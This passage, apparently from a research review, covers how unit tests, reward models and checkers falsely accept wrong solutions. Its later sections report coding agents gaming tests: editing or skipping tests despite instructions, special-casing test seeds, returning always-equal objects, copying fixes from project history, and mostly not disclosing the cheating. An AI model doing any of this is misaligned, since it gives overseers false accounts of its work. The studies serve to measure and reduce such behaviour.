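Stronger models' mistakes pass fixed unit tests more often, as the last section described. Iyengar looked for the same effect in 19 reward models on MATH-500 by comparing wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With a fixed pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19 reward models, but its correct answers also scored higher. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give.

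The reward models were scoring everything from the stronger model higher, and recalibration removed the problem. Unit tests have no pass mark to adjust, so fixing them means writing more tests. Consistent with this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in their synthetic setting that larger generators gained less from optimisation, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller ones. On this point the evidence slightly favours the learned models.

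### An exact checker made worse in seven ways

Faulty verifiers are hard to compare when nobody knows the true score of each answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute that score. The experiment concerns training, so it is only indirect evidence about search.

The task is to explain the decisions of an access-control program, which allows or blocks an AI agent's request according to ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. There are 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, few enough for a computer to check them all and find which features determine each decision. Suppose a rule blocks every request from a user who hasn't logged in. For such a user, login status alone determines the decision, so an explanation that also cites seven other features is padded. The exact checker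 rewards explanations for citing the features that matter and penalises them for citing others.

The researchers then degraded this checker in seven ways and trained a language model with about 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against each version. The exact checker also scored every answer, but the model never received those scores. The table gives the true score on 96 held-out cases, where the model scored 0.731 before this training. Where an entry has two figures, they come from two separate runs.

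| Checker used in training | What is wrong with it | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Doesn't penalise unnecessary features | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random noise | Misreads each feature 5%, 15% or 30% of the time | 0.821; 0.678, 0.648; 0.641 |
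| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Relies on a language model to read which features an explanation cites | 0.865 |

The model learned to exploit a gap in the sufficiency checker. Citing every feature always settles the decision, so the model padded its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. In the first run, this checker gave a score of 0.940 while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The recall-only checker also encouraged padding and gave a score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

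The other faults did different damage. The outcome-only checker soon gave every answer full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing. Random noise wasted part of the signal. Outdated rules and coarse categories did little harm because these checkers, despite giving wrong scores, still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones.

Both checkers that the model exploited were ordinary programs, while the language-model judge caused no measurable harm. This is a counterexample to the idea that fixed rules make a verifier safe. But the judge was used in only one run, and its task, identifying which features an explanation mentions, is much easier than judging whether the explanation is good.

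The researchers could anticipate much of this before training anything. They wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two, counting ties as half. The outcome-only checker did so 50.4% of the time, which is about chance, and the sufficiency checker did so 20.8% of the time. They also recorded whether each checker tended to overrate or underrate explanations. For the same amount of misranking, checkers that overrated did about 2.3 times as much damage in the original experiments as those that underrated.

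The sufficiency checker did less damage in a second implementation, where the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 across ten runs, compared with 0.218 in the original. Every run showed a loss, but it exceeded two standard errors in only seven. The researchers could not explain why the damage was smaller than before.

Misranking also affects best-of-N, as they point out, because the search returns whichever candidate the checker scores highest. The model already cited five or six features on average before this training, so a search with the sufficiency checker would probably have had padded explanations among its candidates.

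### When a program and a judge share the verdict

Many tasks have parts that a program can check exactly and parts that it can't. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, tests AI assistants in a simulated smartphone with email, calendar and shopping apps. Its verifier compares each action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a reference list written by people. Code checks the order and timing of the actions and exact details, such as whether the assistant replied to the right email. A language-model judge decides whether the wording of a message is equivalent to the reference.

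On 450 runs that people had labelled, 99% of the runs the mixed verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language-model judge assessing the whole run alone. The mixed verifier also recognised more of the correct runs, 95% against 83%, so it wasn't just stricter. Exact checks on the parts that allow them can help a great deal.

However, the 99% was measured on a fixed set of runs, so it doesn't predict how well the verifier judges runs optimised to pass. The team learned this when it used an early version of the verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. In the benchmark's search tasks, an assistant can look up any amount of information, but the verifier checks only its final message to the user. The programmatic parts therefore had little to check, and the verdict depended almost entirely on the judge. The assistant learned to fill its message with increasingly complex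 code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong answers.

The team added another judged check, on the style of the message, and reports that this stopped the exploit. Both the weakness and the fix were in the learned part of the verifier. This exploit, too, developed over many training steps, whereas an inference-time search would have to find such a message among its candidates. But a verifier that is mostly a program can still depend on its judge for a whole class of tasks, so an average over all tasks may hide the weakness.

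### Programs that return a score

Search can benefit from stopping at the first pass only when the verifier gives pass/fail verdicts, and some programs return a score instead. If the search keeps the fastest program or the largest packing, the formula for highest-score selection applies just as it does to a reward model. The result depends on the highest-scoring candidates, so a rare exploit with an enormous score is chosen over any number of legitimate solutions, as happened in the circle-packing search.

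A scoring program still has some advantages over a reward model. An engineer can make the program reject overlapping circles before it adds up their radii, and a reward model can't be repaired this way. The engineer can also turn the score into a pass mark by accepting the first packing that beats the human record. The chance of returning an exploit then depends only on how often the generator produces exploits compared with honest solutions that pass. However, the search also stops looking for better packings, and finding those is usually why people chose a numerical score.

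## How often do wrong programs pass unit tests?

Whether wider search helps depends heavily on f, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong candidate. Researchers were measuring the damage from unit tests' false acceptances well before language models could write useful code. Many wrong programs, like "divisible by 4", pass because the tests check too little.

### Repairing programs by search

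Automated program repair was an early form of search against unit tests. A *generate-and-validate* system takes a faulty program and a test suite that exposes the fault, makes small edits called patches, runs the tests on each patched program, and keeps a patch that passes them all. Such systems include RSRepair, AE and GenProg, which produced the sorting routine that always returned an empty list. GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 faults in real open-source programs, and the other teams made similar claims.

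In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches. They also built Kali, a deliberately crude alternative that can only remove functionality, for example by deleting a block of code or making a function return early.

| System | Faults reported fixed | Faults with a patch that really passes the tests | Faults with a correct patch |
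|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | (built for comparison) | 27 | 3 |

For most of the bugs that GenProg reportedly fixed, none of its patches produced the correct output on the tests. Some of the test scripts ignored the program's output and checked only that it finished with exit code 0, which usually means that no error occurred.

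The patches that did pass were rarely correct either. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion. Deleting the faulty code can make the failing test pass, and the other tests still pass if none of them depend on that code. Some of these patches removed features people wanted, and others opened security holes such as buffer overflows. Kali did about as well as the more elaborate systems, so their extra complexity had helped little.

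Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced no patches, which is better than producing wrong ones but shows that weak tests were not its only problem. A later system's larger search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults, but GenProg's space contained only 3 of those patches. The tests also gave the search little guidance. Usually only one test failed at the start, so no patch could score higher than the unrepaired program without passing every test.

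*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examines what happens when such a search has more patches to choose from. Long and Rinard tested two newer systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 of the same faults, leaving out the other 36 because they turned out to be deliberate changes in behaviour. They let the systems edit more places in each program and make more kinds of edit, which gave 16 search spaces per fault, and allowed up to 12 hours for each search.

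For 45 of the 69 faults, none of the search spaces contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no space contained more than one correct patch. Wrong patches that passed the tests typically outnumbered correct ones by a factor of hundreds to a thousand. For faults in PHP, whose test suite was about ten times as large as any other in the set, the factor was only in the tens.

If 500 wrong patches pass for every correct one, a search that tries patches in random order and stops at the first one that passes would find the correct one about once in 500 searches. SPR and Prophet did far better. Their original search space contained correct patches for 19 faults, and the first patch to pass was correct for 11 of them with SPR and 15 with Prophet. Both try likely patches first, SPR by following hand-written rules and Prophet by using a model trained on successful human patches. A language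 model has the same kind of advantage on a larger scale, because it has also learned from human code what a plausible fix looks like.

Larger search spaces contained correct patches for more faults, yet the systems often found correct patches for fewer. They had more candidates to test in the same time, and a wrong patch was more likely to pass the tests before they reached the correct one. The earlier formula, in which more draws never lower the success rate, doesn't apply here because it assumes a fixed generator. Enlarging the search space changes the mix of candidates, and the added candidates that passed were overwhelmingly wrong.

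### Short problems with two sets of tests

Measuring false acceptances requires a verifier and a more reliable way to tell which programs are correct. For HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, the few tests that come with each problem can serve as the verifier. The extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests and so provide the more reliable check.

Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine whether a program was actually correct. They collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Each model's precision ceiling was the share of accepted programs that also passed the extended tests.

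The ceiling on accuracy with unlimited attempts rose almost linearly with a model's accuracy on a single attempt. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and in many cases even unlimited attempts by a weaker model couldn't match one attempt by GPT-4o. Coding problems with poor tests caused most of the difference. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems analysed, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct.

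Most of the wrong programs shown look like ordinary mistakes. One model's program had to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded each number down to an integer. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another program had to sort number words such as "three" and "nine" but dropped duplicates. A third had to subtract the first odd number in a list from the first even one, but it returned a positive result even when the answer was negative.

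Stroebl and colleagues then looked for the best number of attempts when wrong answers are penalized. They took 200 programs per HumanEval problem, shuffled them 1,000 times, and stopped at the first program that passed. The penalty for a wrong answer ranged from zero to eight times the value of a correct one. The best number of attempts was often below ten. It was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models, especially when the penalty was small, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

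Their model, in which each rejection makes it more likely that the problem is hard, helps to explain the low numbers. In the model's version of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of problems are easy and Llama solves them 87% of the time. It solves the other 42%, the hard ones, 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, therefore can't exceed 96% on easy problems or 37% on hard ones, so attempting a hard problem loses value on average once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 times the reward for a right one.

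With those rates, the best number of attempts is three if the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.7, two if it is 1, and one if it is 2. Two attempts settle 99% of the easy problems, so almost all the remaining problems are hard.

Stroebl and colleagues reported the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, which falls as models get stronger. In 2026, Iyengar reanalysed the same released programs and measured f, the share of *wrong* programs that the tests accept, which rises as models get stronger. Ranking models by accuracy and by f gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across 10 on MBPP.

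A strong model's higher accuracy can make up for its higher f, as in the earlier example, but only to a point. At the same accuracy, raising f from 1.5% (the weakest model) to 31% (GPT-4o) divides the odds that an accepted program is correct by about 20. If the weak model solves 10% of a set of problems, the strong model has to solve about 70% of them for its accepted programs to be equally reliable. Suppose that on harder problems the strong model solved only half and the weak model still solved 10%. If the same values of f held, 24% of the strong model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's, even though a single attempt by the strong model would succeed far more often.

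### Training against thin tests

Reinforcement learning rewards every program that passes the tests, so thin tests could teach a model to write more wrong programs that pass. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this by training two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. The reward for one copy came from the original MBPP tests, about three per problem, and the reward for the other came from only the extra MBPP+ tests, about 105 per problem. Training was otherwise identical, with the same 250 problems and 400 steps. Zhang ran each version five times and repeated the experiment with two other small model families.

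Before training, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones (false acceptances). This check predicted the training results well. During training, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests on the 77 problems where the check had found false acceptances, compared with 2.1% on the others. Training also revealed false acceptances on 74 problems where the check had found none, so 16 programs per problem are enough to find the worst tests but too few to certify good ones.

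The reward didn't increase the share of wrong programs. Of the rewarded programs, 14.5% failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. The share didn't grow in 800-step runs in the other two families either, although the data from one were noisy enough that a rise of about four points would probably have gone unnoticed. On unseen problems, the model trained on the original tests finished 0.2 points behind the other, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points.

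The models made the same mistakes before training. Zhang sampled the untrained models on 11 problems with persistent leaks and kept only the programs that passed the original tests. On 9 of the 11, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as it was after training. The models also hadn't converged on a single trick. On the problem with the most confirmed wrong programs, all 55 were different, and a scan for signs of deliberate exploits found none.

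The training method helps explain this. It compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group average. Correct and wrong programs earn the same reward if they pass, so training doesn't favour the wrong ones. It can reinforce wrong programs without also reinforcing correct ones only when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of groups with at least one pass.

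If the tests only selected from mistakes the model already made, search at inference time would select from the same mistakes without any training. Zhang's map should then predict where such a search will return wrong programs. But the models in this experiment had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training could give different results. In *Countdown-Code*, where models could edit the test itself and had seen a few examples of cheating, training did make exploitation much more common.

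### When the longer tests are wrong

These experiments treat the extended tests as the truth, but extended tests can reject correct programs. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs from the Qwen runs that had earned a reward and then failed the extra tests. Only 47.6% were definitely wrong. In most of the others, an extra test had the wrong expected answer, used an input the problem ruled out, enforced a convention the problem left open, or hit a time limit. The estimate started at 68.8% and fell as Zhang found more of these cases. For the other two model families, the estimates were 45.4% and 62.8%, and the 62.8% figure came from the least thorough audit.

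Stroebl and colleagues ran into the same issue. On 28 MBPP problems, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. The main cause was a comparison function that crashed on very large numbers. They excluded these problems. If the extended tests had been the verifier, search would probably never have found a program that passed on those problems. Stroebl and colleagues thought this case might not arise in practice.

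When the verifier rejects a correct program, it usually only wastes time, but when the extended tests used as ground truth reject one that the verifier accepted, the program is counted as a false acceptance. This error inflates the measured f most for strong models. If the extended tests wrongly reject 2% of correct programs, f hardly changes for a model that is right 10% of the time, but for a model that is right 90% of the time, a real f of 19% would be measured as 31%.

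Faulty extended tests may therefore explain part of the rise in f that Iyengar found, but probably not all of it. The models fell in the same order on CodeContests, where a different set of tests determined which programs were correct.

### Audits of larger programming tasks

Changes to a whole codebase are harder to test than short Python functions. Benchmarks of larger tasks, such as SWE-bench, give a model a software repository and a description of the change to make, then run a fixed set of tests. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 frontier-model attempts that had passed such tests on five benchmarks, and concluded that 1,545 of them (34.4%) broke a requirement of the task.

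The TestJack system examines each passing attempt separately. A language-model agent splits the task description into requirements, notes which ones the existing tests don't check, and looks for possible faults in the attempt. It then writes a test for each possible fault. The test counts against the attempt only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the attempt fails it. A second model checks that the task description requires the tested behaviour.

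| Benchmark | Source of the tests | Passing attempts | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The developers' own fix | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | Written for the benchmark | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | The developers' own change, then human review | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | Written for the benchmark | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | Written for the benchmark | 28 | 53.6% |

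DeepSWE accounts for almost two thirds of the attempts, so it largely determines the overall rate. Across the other four benchmarks, 18.6% of attempts were found wrong. The rows are not strictly comparable, because both SWE-bench rows come from a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others come from a mixture. Still, the two highest rates are on benchmarks whose creators wrote new tests to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. Those benchmarks also have longer tasks, which probably give a model more requirements to miss.

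In one DeepSWE task, the model had to extend a small programming language so that programs could assign values to every second element of a list, or to a list in reverse order. Its code worked when the new values came from a separate list, but when a program assigned a list to its own reverse, the code overwrote values it still needed to read. The official tests used only separate lists, so they did not expose this bug.

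The 34.4% combines honest mistakes with code that targets the tests, because TestJack refutes both. The figure also depends on a model's reading of the task. The reference solution can confirm that a test's expected result is achievable, but only the second model judges whether the task description requires it. The audit tries to set aside ambiguous descriptions, which it reports as faults in the benchmark.

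Other audits also found many false acceptances, though they counted them differently. In *SWE-Bench+*, which Yao and colleagues cite, people inspected one agent's patches for SWE-bench by hand. The agent's success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97% after they excluded patches that had passed because of weak tests or leaked solutions. An audit that Zhang cites counted tasks rather than patches, and found that 25% to 28.5% of the tasks it examined in two public sets accepted at least one wrong solution. That figure can easily be higher than the share of accepted patches that are wrong, since a task is counted even if only one of its many accepted patches is wrong.

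The figures for SWE-bench Verified and Pro come from two separate attempts per task, not a search that continued until a program passed. Tasks that the model passes more often count more in these figures, so the figures mostly reflect easy tasks. A search that kept sampling would also return programs for hard tasks, where a larger share of passing programs is usually wrong. By that reasoning, resampling against the SWE-bench Verified tests would return wrong patches more than 7.6% of the time.

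### Making the tests stronger

The simplest remedy is to add more test inputs. MBPP+ generates them automatically and uses a reference solution to produce the expected outputs. Among the programs from Zhang's untrained Qwen model that passed the original MBPP tests, about 15% failed the extra tests, or just under 14% after excluding faults in the tests. It is unknown how many wrong programs pass both suites.

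Another method is to break a correct program on purpose and check whether the tests catch it. If the leap-year function still passes the tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024 without its century rule, the suite is missing a test, such as one for 1900. SWE-ABS does this for repository tasks. It alters the reference patch and writes tests that reject the altered versions. It also writes tests for code that the existing suite never runs.

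Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on three of their benchmarks, and its new tests rejected 248 of 2,931 passing attempts, or 8.5%. These tests caught only 9.9% of the attempts that the full TestJack audit had refuted. SWE-ABS writes all its tests before it receives any attempts, so it cannot tailor them to the errors in a particular attempt. However, this comparison favours TestJack because it treats TestJack's verdicts as correct.

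Tools can also run a candidate and the reference solution on the same inputs and look for differences. Deciding which differences matter is difficult because a reference solution contains choices that the task left open, such as the wording of an error message. PatchDiff is one such tool. According to Yao and colleagues, reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the patches it flagged as different to be wrong, and they couldn't judge most of the others.

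Auditing every attempt with TestJack is expensive, so the team also tried auditing up to three randomly chosen attempts per task and running the resulting tests on all the others. This cost 85% less and caught 72% of the attempts that the full audit had refuted, but only 49% of its rejections matched the full audit's. Yao and colleagues mainly blame ambiguous task descriptions, because a test of something the description only hints at does much more harm when it applies to every attempt than when it applies to one. Stricter tests seem to bring more false rejections, as NVIDIA's stricter panel did.

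Stronger tests can be valuable to a search even if they let some wrong programs through. In the hard task from earlier, one candidate in a thousand is correct and the tests accept one wrong candidate in a hundred. If stronger tests catch 90% of those false acceptances and still accept every correct program, the precision ceiling rises from 9% to 50%. If they catch 99%, it rises to 91%.

The main obstacle is that all of these methods rely on a reference solution, which someone searching for a new program doesn't have. The exception is when people want a faster or tidier version of a program that already works, since the old version can supply the expected outputs. Otherwise, a person or a model has to write the tests. Stroebl and colleagues expect model-written tests to introduce false rejections of their own and to vary in quality from one model to another.

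A language model could instead read the accepted programs and pick out the wrong ones, but Zhang's results suggest that this works best when the generator is weak. Zhang gave judges correct and wrong programs that had all passed the original tests, and measured how often a judge rated a correct program above a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 89% to 96% on programs from the small trained models. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judged their own and each other's programs, they scored only 59% to 64%.

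The two models gave similar results as judges, so the difficulty seems to lie in the programs rather than in models being lenient towards their own work. Zhang presents this as an exploratory result from two models on one set of problems.

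## When do coding systems target the tests instead of the task?

Most of the wrong programs in the last section contained ordinary mistakes that the tests missed. A coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, can also pass by targeting the tests themselves. It often has access to the directory that contains them and can run them repeatedly, so it may know exactly which outputs they expect.

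### Fitting the tests, changing them and skipping them

*The Verification Horizon* lists seven behaviours that can let a model pass a task without doing the debugging it is supposed to require. The Qwen Team ran an automated review of the records of one of its models working on training tasks from real software projects, counting how often each behaviour appeared and how often those attempts passed.

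| Behaviour | Share of all attempts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Adjusting the code to how the grader is expected to work | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the test harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix online | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
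| Changing the tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| All attempts | | 60.0% |

Searching the history, looking up the fix and retrieving a solution are forms of solution contamination, and the copied code usually works. The other four behaviours involve the tests or the grading.

In the Carbon example, the agent fitted its code to the date library's tests. It noticed that the tests used the library's default conversion factors between units of time and expected calendar arithmetic, so it made its code check for those defaults and behave differently when it found them. In the example of changing the tests, from the web framework Django, the agent acknowledged an instruction to leave the tests alone, then added a new file to the test directory anyway. In the example of skipping checks, from the web browser qutebrowser, the agent planned a rule to skip certain tests on some versions of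 the underlying software.

All three examples are ambiguous, so the table counts suspicious behaviour rather than proven exploits. A date library may have good reason to treat its defaults specially, the new Django file was meant to reproduce the bug, and projects routinely skip tests on versions that lack a feature. Attempts that fitted or altered the tests passed less often than average. The Qwen Team attributes this to its earlier precautions, such as deleting later changes from each project's history, but agents may also resort to these behaviours mostly when they are already stuck.

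*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) gives examples that are harder to excuse. In a public set of solutions used to train a coding model, one accepted patch detected the tests' random seeds from the random-number generator's state and returned answers from a built-in table. Another made an exception for the exact location in the data that the test checked.

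### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed the ambiguity by making it impossible to pass the tests honestly. It took tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written task.

One version changes a single expected value, such as making a test of the leap-year function expect true for 1900. The other keeps the original test and adds a contradictory copy, so the function would have to return both true and false for 1900. In either case a correct program fails, and any program that passes must have violated the written task. For SWE-bench, the researchers also discarded altered tests that the original fix or an empty patch could pass. They couldn't do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

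Agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task.

GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory copies, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3 on the contradictory tasks. Models cheated much less on the short problems, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one changed value. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

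The models also differed in how they cheated. On the tasks with contradictory copies, over 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used special-casing and two subtler methods. One returns an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with. The other counts calls so that the same input can produce different answers, as two contradictory tests require.

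Several changes to the set-up affected these rates:

- **Instructions.** On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest. For o3 the rate fell from above 85% to 33%. The wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.
- **Repeated attempts.** Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions raised the success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. It raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.
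- **A way out.** Giving agents a phrase to submit when a task seemed faulty cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

### Newer models and an objection

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested newer models on a similar but smaller set of 20 Python tasks, each with four sound tests and one that contradicted the description. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120 attempts each. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3 were added later; one cheated in 69% of its attempts and the other in all of them. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut when asked what it would do in workplace dilemmas.

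Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that when tests contradict the task description, an agent can repair an assignment it considers broken and say so openly, which isn't really cheating. The objection has some merit, because Ozer and Nti had told the agents to follow the description but also that a task counted as accepted when all tests passed. When they added one sentence saying that the description takes priority over a contradictory test, no agent cheated in any of the 280 attempts across all seven models.

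But the models did not openly disclose most of their cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly reported it only 27% of the time. The objection also doesn't explain the SWE-bench results, where GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the tasks despite a strict prompt. Clear instructions seem to work well on small functions and less well on large codebases, though this comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different models.

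*CheatBench* plants opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of work and avoids obviously impossible tasks. Its software category measures whether an agent looks for the existing fix, not whether it tampers with tests. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the fix in the software tasks, but it cheated on every creative-writing task by reading a reference story. A cheating rate of zero in one setting is therefore weak evidence about the rate in another.

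### Deliberate exploits and weak checks

Designed traps show what models will do, but not how often such behavior affects ordinary benchmark scores. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They call a pass *unearned* if it doesn't reflect a real solution. They call an unearned pass a *violation* only if there is evidence that the agent knowingly used a specific bypass or misrepresentation that affected, or was meant to affect, the grade.

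One violation came from a task whose prompt revealed the first six characters of the answer, a long code computed from an image. The agent made up a constant that happened to produce a code with the same six characters. By contrast, another agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file, although the grading criteria required an existing one. It should not have passed, but the fault was in the check, which did not enforce that requirement.

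The violation rates on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of larger software changes, varied greatly by model:

| Model | Tasks passed and compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

These figures count a task if any passing attempt on it contains a violation, so models with more attempts have more chances to be caught. Luo and colleagues also kept each benchmark run's original settings, so agents in some runs may have had information that others lacked. The recent fall might therefore partly reflect tighter limits on what agents could access. A drop in the number of passed tasks explains only a little of the fall, since Fable 5 had violations on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

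The violations were mostly solution contamination, in which agents found the official fix in the project's history, so the tests usually hadn't accepted a wrong program. This problem doesn't arise when searching for a program that nobody has written yet, because there is no fix to copy. Rates were lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 13% of the tasks compared and no other model named was above 5%.

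How evaluators score cheating can also greatly change a headline result. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

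### How many training tasks accept a wrong patch?

Rajan asked how many tasks a model could deliberately exploit. For each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the bug report, the failing tests and the beginning of the correct patch, and asked it for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. A patch counted as an exploit only if it passed the tests but gave a different result from the correct patch on at least one other input.

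Given the same instructions and tests, Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%, so a task's resistance to exploitation depends partly on which model attacks it. A patch that behaves differently from the correct one isn't always wrong, however. Only 8.2% of the tasks with Sonnet 4 and 21.8% with Sonnet 5.5 had an exploit that differed from the correct patch on an input the bug report describes.

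Rajan also repeated the Sonnet 5.5 runs without showing the model any of the correct patch. Nearly a third of the patches that passed were the correct fix, even though the model was supposed to avoid it. If a bug needs only a small change, the simplest way to pass the tests may be to fix it.

Training data shows which solutions the tests actually rewarded, not just which ones an attack could get past them. Rajan compared 873 passing solutions that had been used to train an open coding model with the correct fixes. On an input from the task description, 19.4% gave a different answer. A language model judged that 6.9% were wrong and that the rest of the differing solutions were either unclear or differed harmlessly, for example in the order of their output. Reviews by two models put the figure for wrong solutions between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person checked the labels.

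The wrong solutions included the special-casing described earlier and apparently ordinary mistakes, such as a program that loaded only 400 of the 589 required components. Both kinds earned the same reward. The distinction matters in reinforcement learning, where deliberate exploitation might spread as a habit. In a single search, it mainly determines which repair to make, since a more thorough test would catch the missing components, but catching the seed-recognising patch might require new seeds.

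Audit results can also differ sharply. Rajan reports that a model review of 1,344 passing patches from the DeepSWE leaderboard judged 12 (0.9%) to be wrong. The TestJack audit in the last section refuted 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE attempts it examined. The two audits covered different attempts, but the gap is so large that they probably applied very different standards.

### Does a wider search find more exploits?

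If each candidate has some chance of exploiting the tests, a wider search is more likely to contain at least one exploit, and a verifier vulnerable to that exploit will accept it. If Claude Opus 5.5 had a 1% chance of cheating on each attempt at Ozer and Nti's tasks, there would still be a 30% chance of seeing no cheating in 120 attempts. Even at that rate, a search that drew 100 candidates would have a 63% chance of containing at least one exploit.

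As with any false acceptance, whether the search returns the exploit depends on how often genuine solutions pass and on whether the search stops at the first passing solution or keeps the highest-scoring one.

Some direct evidence suggests that more attempts help an attacker. In three runs by Rajan with Sonnet 5.5, each run found exploits for 28 or 29 of the 49 tasks, and together they covered 35. In ImpossibleBench, repeated submissions raised cheating by about five points, but agents received feedback after each failure, so the increase may come from the feedback as well as the extra tries.

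Exploits can also pass from one agent to another. Hu and colleagues showed models reference code containing exploits and also tested what happens when agents revise their work. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the exploits on its first try. After its first submission failed and it received the error messages, it produced an exploit in 15% to 25% of cases with one kind of reference code, though these rates varied considerably between runs.

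They also worked out when exploits spread through a chain of agents that each learn from the passing programs of the one before. Suppose a small share x of the passing programs are exploits, and each agent sees k of them. The chance that it sees an exploit is then about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent shown one exploit copies the method, and u the chance that it solves the task honestly when shown none. Each attempt then produces an exploit with probability of about kxθ and an honest solution with probability of about u, so the new share of exploits is about

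(kθ/u) × x

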